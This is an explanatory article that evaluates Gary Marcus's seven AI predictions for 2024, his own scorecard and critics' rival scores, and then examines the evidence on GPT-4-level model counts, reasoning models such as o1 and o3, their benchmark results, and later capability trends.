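# Gary Marcus's predictions for AI in 2024 and the dispute over his scorecard

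## What did Marcus predict for 2024, and how did he grade himself?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 10 March 2024 he posted seven short predictions about the year in AI on X (formerly Twitter). At the turn of 2025, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". Critics who graded the same list gave him about half marks.

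Marcus earned his doctorate at MIT and was a tenured professor at New York University. He has founded at least two AI start-ups, according to Fortune (2024), and sold one of them to Uber. Most of his forecasts appear in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, which had about 50,000 subscribers by the start of 2025. In May 2023 he appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on AI oversight, seated next to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The two have needled each other in public for years.

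A large language model (LLM) learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT runs on one. Generative AI includes LLMs as well as systems that make images and video. For years developers improved LLMs mainly by scaling, which means using bigger models, more training text and more computing power. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, numbers its main models. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and other developers spent the next year trying to match it. Marcus has long argued that scaling makes these systems more fluent without making them reliable. He thinks LLMs will keep producing hallucinations, false statements presented as fact, because predicting text is different from knowing about the world. When Hoffmann interviewed him for *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he said LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

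### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

The ideas behind the March 2024 list go back at least to Christmas Day 2022, when Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4* (2022). He expected people to love the model ("I guarantee that minds will be blown") and then to rediscover the old faults. From rumours, he believed GPT-4 would be a bigger version of GPT-3, and he argued that it would therefore still have no internal model of how the world works. He predicted that it would make stupid errors that nobody could foresee, reason badly about long and complex situations, and hallucinate often. He also expected programmers to struggle to connect its output to other software, and the model to fall well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to take on more or less any task. Finally, he predicted that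 scaling would help "only to a point" and that within a decade, maybe much sooner, the field would turn to combining LLMs with other techniques.

The Christmas list is easy to confuse with the March 2024 predictions because both have seven items. The Christmas list describes what one model would be like, while the March 2024 list is mostly about the AI industry. Marcus reused the Christmas list for *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, where he replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout, trimmed a few lines, and told readers at the end that he had done so.

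Marcus made his business argument in August 2023, in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023). Valuations assumed markets worth trillions of dollars, while actual revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He thought programmers would keep paying because they know how to find and fix the errors, and so would marketers who need a lot of copy for search engines, but he doubted that those customers could justify the valuations. Web search looked like the only use that was big enough, and hallucinations were a problem there. He concluded that if nobody can fix hallucinations, generative AI probably won't make a trillion dollars a year. If it doesn't make that kind of money, it probably won't have the impact people expect, and governments should stop planning as though it will. Marcus gave no odds and no date for the bubble bursting, so the essay is close to impossible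 to score as a forecast for 2024.

In May 2023, Altman told senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. That October, Marcus considered possible reasons in *What if GPT-5 didn’t meet expectations?* (2023). They included a shortage of cash, which was unlikely because OpenAI had just raised $10 billion, and the expense of training and running such a model. He also guessed that OpenAI had run some early tests, disliked the results, and decided that a merely bigger GPT-4 would disappoint. His new evidence was a news report that OpenAI had cancelled a project named Arrakis. But Arrakis was an attempt to build smaller, more efficient models, so its cancellation is weak evidence about larger ones. Marcus expected valuations to fall fast if GPT-5 disappointed or was delayed indefinitely.

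A month later, Marcus was already claiming vindication. Bill Gates had played down how much GPT-5 would improve on its predecessor, and Altman had given a talk in Cambridge that Marcus took as agreement. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* (2023), Marcus admitted to enjoying this and repeated his call for the field to look for new paradigms.

The last of these forecasts concerned copyright. On 27 December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that their chatbots infringed its copyright on a massive scale. Marcus had been running experiments with Reid Southen, a film concept artist, and within days he posted *Things are about to get a lot worse for Generative AI*. He argued that the problem affected images as well as text, because OpenAI's image software could produce near copies of existing work, even from prompts that named no film or character. Werdmuller (2023),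 who shared the post under the same title, highlighted an example in which the prompt "animated toys" produced what looked like the whole Pixar universe. He added that generative AI can plainly infringe copyright, whatever one thinks of the newspaper's case.

Marcus and Southen published the fuller report, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, in January 2024. They described their examples as existence proofs, in the mathematical sense, which show that copying happens but not how often. They then predicted serious legal trouble for the companies. This was one of Marcus's clearer predictions for the year ahead, but it is not on the list he later called his core set.

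Marcus's newsletter shows no sign of a list of predictions for 2024 published before the year began. Its *Sitemap* for 2023, the index of that year's posts, has titles about GPT-5, OpenAI's valuation and the economics of AI, but none about predictions for the coming year. There is also no trace of a dated list on X at the end of 2023. *2023 in AI predictions*, a compilation that draws heavily on X, includes nothing by Marcus. His absence from it is weak evidence, since its compiler took only a subset of predictions and ended up mostly with people who expected rapid progress.

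Marcus's own account is stronger evidence. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* (August 2024), he listed his best predictions by date: a magazine piece from 2012, the Christmas 2022 list, the "dud" essay, and the seven predictions of March 2024. He included nothing from the end of 2023. In the later review he claimed credit for work as far back as 1998, so he would probably have mentioned a list from only a year earlier. His forecasts for 2024 as a set therefore date from March, ten weeks into the year.

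### The list of 10 March 2024

These are the seven predictions in Marcus's wording, each with a gloss.

1. "7-10 GPT-4 level models": rivals would catch up with OpenAI, and between seven and ten models would be about as capable as GPT-4.
2. "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)": nothing in 2024 would be the kind of leap that people expected from OpenAI's next numbered model.
3. "Price wars": companies selling similar models would undercut one another.
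4. "Very little moat for anyone": a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business, and no AI developer would have much of one.
5. "No robust solution to hallucinations": models would go on stating falsehoods as fact, and no remedy would work dependably.
6. "Modest lasting corporate adoption": businesses would put AI to lasting use only on a modest scale.
7. "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways": the developers would earn little, and would have to share it.

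Marcus's first prediction, that there would be seven to ten GPT-4-level models by December, predicted real growth, but the number was already rising week by week when he posted it on 10 March. GPT-4 and an updated version, GPT-4 Turbo, were already out. Google had released Gemini Ultra 1.0 in February and given a limited group access to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus six days before Marcus's post. Mistral and Inflection had new models that, by their own account, ranked just behind GPT-4. On a strict count, three companies had reached GPT-4's level, and on a generous count at least five had.

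The seven predictions are also less independent than a score out of seven suggests. Four days after the list, on the anniversary of GPT-4's release, Marcus set out much of the same thinking at slightly greater length in *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*. Google and Anthropic had spent a lot of money trying to beat GPT-4 and had not done so decisively. If everyone's models end up about equally good, nobody has much of a moat, customers can shop around, prices fall and profits stay thin. Predictions one, three, four and seven follow from this idea of convergence, so anyone who was right about it would probably get most of those points.

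The birthday post is more hedged than the list. Marcus wrote that the field "might be reaching a plateau", and that there "tentatively seems to be" convergence at GPT-4's level. He acknowledged lots of progress in finding applications and putting models of that class into practice, but said most of the work was preliminary and companies were starting to lower their expectations. He also expected litigation to be a major issue. The version on X is about thirty words long, with little of that caution and no probabilities. Two items give a number, the same range both times, and in the rest readers must decide what "modest", "robust" or "massive" means.

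### The scorecard

In August 2024 Marcus wrote that every one of his seven predictions "has held firm" for every model that any developer had produced since March. He offered this as a reason to take seriously his new forecast that the financial bubble in generative AI would probably collapse before the end of the year. August was too early to judge the list, because OpenAI still had more than four months to release GPT-5, nobody had a full year's profit figures, and five months is not long enough to find out whether corporate adoption lasts.

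Marcus published his full review, the scorecard, at the turn of the year, at the start of the post that made his predictions for 2025. He counted all seven of his 2024 predictions as correct, with "a possible asterisk" for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which is an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had announced o3 in December with striking test results but had not released it or opened it to broad scrutiny. Marcus wrote that there were still many GPT-4-level models with incremental changes, and that OpenAI had produced nothing it thought worthy of the GPT-5 label.

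That last argument judges whether AI advanced by what OpenAI named its models. This is a fair reading of the words in brackets ("no GPT-5") but a less obvious reading of the words before them ("no massive advance"). Further down, in his predictions for 2025, Marcus described reasoning models like o1, o3's predecessor, as quite good at tasks for which developers can create high-quality artificial training data, but only incrementally better than GPT-4 at other tasks. If he is right, the second prediction holds whatever OpenAI calls its products.

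Marcus graded the other six predictions briefly. He wrote that there were now "many" GPT-4-level models but did not count them, so he never checked his predicted range of seven to ten. He also said that there was a price war, very little moat, and still no robust solution to hallucinations. He described corporate adoption as "far more limited than most people expected", but his prediction was that it would be modest, and adoption can fall short of very high expectations and still be more than modest. On profits, he said that most of the companies had lost money and that at least three had gone through near-acquisitions that returned relatively little to their investors. He excluded hardware makers such as Nvidia because Nvidia profits from chips rather than models. This exclusion is reasonable for a prediction about competing model developers, though he did not state it in the list.

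Marcus also graded many older claims, mostly in his own favour. He wrote that his Christmas 2022 predictions had largely held for every model released in 2024, with the seventh, a long-range prediction, still pending. He also wrote that his warning that scaling would run out appeared to have been confirmed in November and December, but he cited comments from industry insiders, which are weaker evidence than measurements. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, still had the physics problems he had pointed out in February, by his account.

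He also conceded several points. He said he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding, but it did, at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He said he had overstated his claim that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment, and he asked for partial credit. He had made that claim more firmly during the year. *The Generative A.I. Grouch*, a blog post that disputes his financial figures, quotes him as writing that "2024 has been the year of AI disillusionment".

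His suggestion that OpenAI might come to look like WeWork, the office-rental company whose enormous valuation collapsed, had not been confirmed either. He still thought it possible, because OpenAI was spending billions and did not expect a profit until at least 2029. AI-generated misinformation had spread, as he had warned in December 2022, but it had done less damage so far than he had feared.

These concessions fall outside the seven predictions, so they did not lower his headline score. The scorecard does not explicitly mention the August forecast of a collapse before the end of the year, which would have been the easiest to grade. The remark about investors comes closest. The review also omits copyright, which appears only among the new predictions, where Marcus expected the lawsuits to continue through 2025.

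For 2025, Marcus changed the format, sorting 25 predictions into high, medium and low confidence. He also defined a "GPT-5 level" model as a huge leap forward across the board, "as judged by community consensus". The 2024 list had given readers no such definition to grade it by.

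## How did critics score the same seven predictions?

The 2024 list came without definitions, so anyone who grades it has to supply them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, did so at Marcus's request and scored it 3.25 out of 7. Commenters under his critique write as if they can use o3 but GPT-5 doesn't exist yet, so the exchange took place between April and August 2025.

Habryka used an inversion test, writing down the opposite of each prediction and asking which version fit events better. For example, the opposite of "seven to ten GPT-4-level models" is "fewer than seven, or more than ten". Using training compute as a rough stand-in for capability, Habryka counted more than twenty such models from more than ten companies, so the opposite fit better. He still gave Marcus 0.35, because the number was not wildly off and the prediction "was pointing at something real".

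Under this test, the grader has to say what would have counted as failure, which Marcus mostly didn't do in his list. But the grader also writes the opposite of each prediction, and the wording can affect the score. For corporate adoption, Habryka's opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. Anything in between would have counted as correct, and Habryka still marked Marcus wrong. For profits, the opposite was that returns would be very low or very high, and that very few or very many companies would take most of them. On that wording, Marcus could be wrong if returns were very low as well as if they were very high, since a developer that loses money hasn't made a modest profit.

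A blogger called lhl had already graded the first four predictions on the social network Nostr around the end of December 2024. lhl opens the post by complaining that Marcus's views on AI have got worse and worse, and checked the list only because someone had pointed out that Marcus did OK on it.

| Prediction | Habryka | lhl | Habryka's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4-level models | 0.35 | 1 | More than 20 models |
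| No massive advance | 0 | 0 | Reasoning models, including o3 |
| Price wars | 1 | ½ | Strong price competition, though less than he expected |
| Very little moat | 0.8 | ½ | Fierce competition, but the same companies stay in front |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | – | Plainly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | – | Even slow-moving industries are rushing to adopt AI |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | – | Very large profits across the industry, above all at Nvidia |
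| Total | 3.25 of 7 | 2 of 4 | |

Habryka's first four marks total 2.15 and the other grader's total 2, but the two graders agree on only one of the four items. On the number of models, lhl gave Marcus the full point after listing thirteen models from nine companies, not counting OpenAI's. Thirteen models is above the predicted range, but nine companies, or ten with OpenAI, would fit it. Marcus may well have meant companies, since his last prediction splits the profits "7-10 ways".

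### Marcus's reply

Habryka thought arguing for a score of 4 out of 7 wouldn't be crazy, but 5 would be "seriously stretching things". Marcus replied in the thread that the critique was "incredibly uncharitable" and biased, and that almost any set of predictions would suffer if somebody picked at it this way.

The zero for the second prediction annoyed Marcus most. He wrote that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and that he had taken a risk by saying it wasn't. He had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick, and OpenAI had not met it. He also accused Habryka of inventing his own definition of profits. He argued that a proof of concept doesn't count as adoption, and pointed to surveys of companies that had tried AI without getting the returns they expected. He said he would respond in more detail to a balanced study of his predictions over time, going back to a 1998 article.

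Marcus conceded more about the number of models than he had in the scorecard. He agreed that seven to ten was an underestimate, but wanted credit because only about two GPT-4-level models existed when he made the prediction, and people were surprised to hear they would become common. But three companies had reached that level by 10 March on a strict count, so he was predicting less growth than he remembered. He had also given an upper limit, which makes an underestimate a miss even if the direction was right, so by his own account in the thread, seven out of seven is too high.

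The commenters were divided. One, robo, was surprised to agree with Marcus on almost everything. Robo said that GPT-5 had not appeared and that the gains from scale seemed to have slowed after GPT-4. Many companies in California were trying to make AI useful, robo added, but fewer were doing so elsewhere, and robo doubted that these efforts would last. Another commenter agreed with Marcus that he clearly hadn't meant chip makers' profits, but found his other complaints weak. Marcus had chosen to give a range with an upper limit, this commenter argued, so graders could fairly hold him to it.

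A third commenter thought that Marcus and Habryka simply moved among people with very different expectations, and saw the critique as a conciliatory gesture. The commenter suggested that Marcus and someone from Habryka's circle jointly write predictions for mid-2026 and clear up the ambiguities in advance.

Much of the gap between the two scores comes from two definitions. If GPT-5 is the standard for the second prediction, Marcus gains one point. If the seventh covers only companies that develop models, and their losses count as "modest profits", he gains up to 0.9 more. With the same facts about 2024, these two changes would raise Habryka's total from 3.25 to as much as 5.15.

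### Vague words, double predictions and baselines

Marcus's prediction of "modest lasting corporate adoption" can be read in two ways. Habryka took it to mean that adoption would be both modest and lasting. He accepted that Marcus might have meant that only a modest amount of adoption would last, which he thought was easier to defend but very hard to judge at the end of the year.

One commenter proposed a practical test for lasting adoption, with warehouse robots as the example. Adoption would look lasting if a company tried a robot in a corner of one warehouse, extended it to most of the building over the next two quarters and then started on a second warehouse, but not if the company was still running the small trial at the end of the year. Habryka liked the idea but knew of no data that would settle the matter.

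Critics also disagreed about "price wars." Habryka gave it a full point, while lhl gave it half a point because prices had fallen in regular steps rather than in a frenzy. One commenter thought the prediction was false because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month. Another objected that $20 now bought a very different product.

The second prediction has a different problem, because it makes claims about both a massive advance and GPT-5, and the advance can come without a GPT-5. A commenter pointed out that if OpenAI had called one of its reasoning models GPT-5, the verdict could have flipped even though the technology was the same. This commenter gave more weight to the words about an advance, but would have accepted half credit. Another said that Marcus had taken less of a risk than he claimed, because adding "or disappointing GPT-5" protected him against an early release.

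The name GPT-5 turned out to be a poor measure of progress anyway. OpenAI released a GPT-5 in August 2025, and Marcus, in *GPT-5: Overdue, Overhyped and Underwhelming*, called it just the latest incremental advance. He wrote that the prediction he had got most deeply wrong was that OpenAI would save the name for something truly remarkable. OpenAI could also withhold the name from a large improvement, so the absence of a GPT-5 in 2024 can't show that no large advance took place.

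Marcus's complaint about the zero raises the question of whether a forecaster should get credit for saying what informed people already believed. On GPT-5 he has a decent case. Habryka doubted that anyone in late 2023 had expected it within a few months, and a commenter who looked up old prediction markets found Habryka mostly right, since the odds of a release or announcement during 2023 had never risen above 13%.

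But Marcus's prediction was about 2024. In January of that year, a market put the chance of GPT-5 being released before January 2025 at 76%, and in May the median estimate for its release was December. Bettors therefore probably still expected GPT-5 in 2024 when Marcus posted his list in March. "Practically everybody" is an exaggeration, but his prediction went against the outcome they thought more likely.

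Marcus's prediction about the number of models looks less impressive when compared with what some others expected. The commenter who saw an olive branch recalled that by mid-2023 people in Habryka's circle commonly expected dozens of GPT-4-level models before long, based on estimates of computing power and projections of how many chips Nvidia would make. Seven to ten looked cautious to them, though it looked bold to the people Marcus talked to. This is one person's memory of what friends believed, so it is weaker evidence than a market price. The commenter added that Marcus would have won the point if he had written "7+".

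If the predictions had included probabilities, critics could have rewarded boldness properly. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, so the January market's 76% scores 0.76², or about 0.58. A forecaster who had put the chance at 20% would score 0.04.

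The same forecaster would have had almost no room to beat the consensus on hallucinations, because hardly anyone expected a cure within the year. A simple count out of seven gives the two predictions equal credit. Marcus gave no probabilities in March 2024, so nobody can work out his score.

One commenter rewrote the GPT-5 prediction so that people could check it. In this version, no AI system released to the public in 2024 would improve on GPT-4's broad capabilities as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3's. To disprove the prediction, the gain would also have to appear to come from more pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text).

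The new wording addresses most of the disputes in the thread. It excludes the unreleased o3 and any reasoning model whose gains didn't come from pretraining, and it defines how large a "massive" advance has to be. Graders would still have to judge how large a "qualitative advance" was, and the commenter suggested using benchmarks or particular tasks to define that more precisely.

The commenter thought the reworded prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, but also fairly uncontroversial, at least among people they knew. They had no reason to expect more than a "GPT-4.65" by the end of 2024. The rewording would have greatly weakened Marcus's claim to have been bold.

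### Later lists and later scores

Marcus's list for 2025 is easier to grade. He put seventeen predictions under high confidence, six under medium and two under low, and said the forecasting site Metaculus was setting up a page for them. In December 2025 he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.

That is 94%, but many of the seventeen predictions were safe. Marcus predicted separately that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt generative AI", and these three predictions overlap heavily. He also predicted that copyright lawsuits would continue and that the US would still have very little regulation to protect consumers.

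He also never said what probability "high confidence" stood for. The count leaves out the medium- and low-confidence predictions, so it can't show whether they came true less often, as they should have if the labels were informative.

Marcus's list for 2026 has only six or seven predictions and no confidence levels. One is that 2025 "will be known as the year of the peak bubble", although valuations "may go up before they fall". No one can grade this prediction until some time after valuations fall, if they do. He also predicted that his 2026 forecasts would be less accurate than those for 2025, because the field had become more open-minded and so harder to predict.

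Jessica Taylor marked one of Marcus's forecasts correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. He had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Most of the other predictions about 2025 that she evaluated had overestimated progress, though she warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

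Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a prediction market on a later set of his forecasts, includes a note from its creator calling Marcus's verdicts on his own 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable". The creator is critical of anyone scoring their own predictions.

Self-grading can still produce a mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts by published rules. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, which comes to 57% with half credit for partial hits. Habryka's score for Marcus's predictions, 3.25 out of 7, is 46%. The comparison is rough because neither figure accounts for how hard the predictions were, but a score near half is not unusual for specific forecasts about AI.

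The most ambitious attempt to grade Marcus covers much more than the seven predictions. In March 2026, Dave Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* presented a dataset of 2,218 claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Goldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT process the posts separately, then reconciled the results. He concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that can be checked, and was most accurate about specific technical faults.

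Goldblatt gave some of the figures in a discussion on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. The site frontpage reproduces the discussion. In the dataset, 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations are rated as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a bubble are rated as contradicted. Goldblatt added that the evidence most strongly contradicted the claims that deep learning is "hitting a wall", and that Marcus made more of these claims even as the contradictions accumulated.

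The main weakness is that LLMs did all the scoring and no human checked the verdicts. The figures come from the Claude half of the project, which stored each verdict without its reasons or sources. When a commenter asked why two claims about self-driving cars counted as supported, Goldblatt admitted that the dataset couldn't show why and said the result was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". He also had no good answer to the objection that an LLM was judging claims about LLMs.

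The choice of claims is also a problem. Another commenter found that many of the supported claims were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, such as the remark that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. A simple percentage gives that remark the same weight as a forecast of a financial crash.

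## Did 2024 bring a massive advance, and were hallucinations solved?

Three of Marcus's seven predictions are about the technology itself. He was right that nobody would solve hallucinations in 2024 and that OpenAI wouldn't release a GPT-5. He was mostly wrong that there would be no massive advance, because reasoning models brought one. His prediction of seven to ten GPT-4-level models was probably too low, although the count falls within that range under a strict enough definition of "GPT-4 level".

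### Counting GPT-4-level models

Habryka based his figure of more than 20 on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing power goes into AI models. Epoch lists models whose training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. It estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. If a developer has disclosed a model's size and the amount of training text, Epoch can calculate the total fairly directly. For models like GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, it estimates the total from scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. When Epoch tried this on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

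The list has 33 models, but it runs from GPT-4 in 2023 to mid-2025. Habryka named 20 models for 2024, from eleven companies, and expected many of another 22 borderline models to qualify. At least four of his 20 are doubtful. Inflection-2 came out in November 2023 and Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it the following April, and Epoch thinks o1-mini is probably too small to reach the threshold. Removing those four still leaves 16 models from eleven companies, both numbers above Marcus's limit.

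The choice of threshold makes a bigger difference, since 10²⁵ is only about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. If a model has to match GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵, nine of the 16 remain, from eight companies, and both counts fall within Marcus's range. (The nine include o1. Epoch gives no figure for it, but thinks OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.) This stricter threshold excludes Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at about 1.6 × 10²⁵, though the gap between 1.6 and 2.1 is well within Epoch's margin of error. Including them brings the total to eleven models, one more than the top of Marcus's range.

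Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability, because developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the line, but its test scores were what Epoch would have expected from about 1.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek's V3 isn't among the 33 either, though Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that some people considered it the best open-source model when it came out just before Christmas 2024. A count based on compute therefore probably misses some models that could do what GPT-4 did.

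If "7-10" means "at least seven", Marcus was right on all of these counts. If ten is an upper limit, he was right only under a strict threshold or a count of companies, such as lhl's, which came to nine or ten. The most natural reading is that he meant a range of seven to ten models, which was too low.

### From bigger models to reasoning models

Before reasoning models, LLMs answered more or less at once and used about as much computation per word on hard questions as on easy ones. OpenAI trained o1, released as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. o1 writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and it can drop one approach and try another. Using more computing power at the time of answering can therefore improve answers without a bigger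 model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives one account of why this matters. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memory doesn't help much. On this account, an ordinary LLM stores millions of small programs picked up from human text. It can fetch and run the one that fits a question, but it can't combine several into a new one for an unfamiliar task. o3 appears to search through many possible chains of steps, probably with another model judging which look promising, until it has built one that works. ARC Prize described this mechanism as speculation.

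The scores announced for o3 in December 2024 were far above GPT-4's. The version released to the public in April 2025 scored between the two.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | near 0% | under 2% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | under 2% |
| o1 | 32% at most | under 2% |
| o3, as announced in December 2024 | 75.7% or 87.5% | just over 25% |
| o3, as released in April 2025 | 41% or 53% | about 10% |

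The o1 score on ARC-AGI comes from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. OpenAI also reported large gains on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 had scored a little under 40%, and OpenAI reported 78% for o1 and about 88% for o3.

In December, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI at a cost of about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, at roughly $4,560 a puzzle. A person would do one for about $5. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public practice puzzles. Those were separate from the 100 puzzles in the test, but ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

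OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computing power available for each question. It scored 41% on a low setting and 53% on a medium one. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, it scored below 3%.

The FrontierMath result is harder to interpret. Epoch created this benchmark from new, unpublished maths problems, and OpenAI's funding of the work became public on the day o3 was unveiled. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them. Meyer reports that Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful"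 and accused OpenAI of trying to look closer to AGI than it was.

Epoch's own test of the released o3 gave about 10%. BusinessGhana reports that the 25% was probably an upper bound from a version with more computing power. Even 10% is at least five times the best score any model had achieved before OpenAI announced o3. But *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that some of the problems needed fewer ideas than their creators expected, so people who can't see the questions have trouble telling what a given score means.

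### The case for and against a massive advance

OpenAI released nothing called GPT-5 in 2024, although the January market had put the chance of a release at 76% and the median date on another set of questions was September. Marcus's prediction was therefore risky, but less so than the 76% suggests, because his wording also covered a GPT-5 that arrived and disappointed. If any GPT-5 released that year had a one-in-three chance of disappointing, his chance of being right was 24% plus a third of 76%, or about 49%. It would be higher for anyone who thought a disappointment more likely.

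The leap in scale that people expected from GPT-5 didn't happen in 2024 either. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. On Epoch's figures, then, no model released in 2024 had even five times GPT-4's training compute. A commenter under Habryka's critique put the usual increase between whole-number GPT models at about a hundredfold.

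The case for a massive advance rests on reasoning models. Habryka relied partly on o3, and one commenter objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew what the December version was like to use. But the case doesn't depend on o3, because people could use o1 before the end of the year, and it had scored 32% on a test where GPT-4o scored 5%.

The best evidence is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), because it looks at trends over several years rather than at a single launch. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Across three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Epoch links the change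 to the release of reasoning models in 2024, though it can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power when answering, which all arrived within a few months of one another.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch had only about a year of earlier results to compare. The other three measures mostly cover programming and maths, where reinforcement learning works well because software can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. This fits Marcus's view in the scorecard that reasoning models had improved a lot at only some kinds of task.

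Commenters on Habryka's critique had a similar disagreement. One added up the progress from GPT-4 Turbo to the best models of late 2024 and thought it probably matched the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Another argued that a better base model improves the results of every other technique, while a reasoning model doesn't. This commenter suspected that OpenAI had released reasoning models to distract investors from its lack of a good new base model.

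Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance" was mostly wrong, though the part in brackets was right. He didn't limit the prediction to any field, and a break in the trend in both maths and programming is hard to reconcile with it. His description of where the gains were was more accurate.

The same evidence supports Marcus's older argument about scaling. ARC Prize wrote that nobody could get o3's results by giving GPT-4 more computing power, and that further progress would need new ideas. Marcus had been saying much the same for years. In March 2024 he doesn't seem to have allowed for the possibility that one of those ideas would arrive within months.

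### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and later progress

OpenAI released its next larger base model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates from benchmark scores that it used about three times GPT-4's training compute, while commenters under Habryka's critique put it at ten times. One of them believed OpenAI had meant to call it GPT-5 and changed its mind. Another replied that GPT-4.5 was the natural name for a tenfold increase, but agreed that OpenAI seemed disappointed with it. If the first commenter is right, Marcus's "disappointing GPT-5" was a good description of a model OpenAI was working on in 2024.

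When OpenAI finally released a model named GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus described a dismal reception. By his account, 3,000 people successfully petitioned for the return of an older model. On Polymarket, a betting site, OpenAI's chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Marcus is not neutral, and the Polymarket odds compare OpenAI with its rivals rather than GPT-5 with GPT-4. He also conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his first questions correctly before it did badly on images.

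An independent measurement also makes GPT-5 look like a modest step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hires skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is likely to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, stresses that this measures task difficulty, and that a model usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. GPT-5's horizon was about a quarter longer than Grok 4's, the previous longest. GPT-5 probably underwhelmed people partly because o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the improvement over GPT-4.

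Horizons have grown quickly since then. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about twelve. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a full working week, and the length they could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months.

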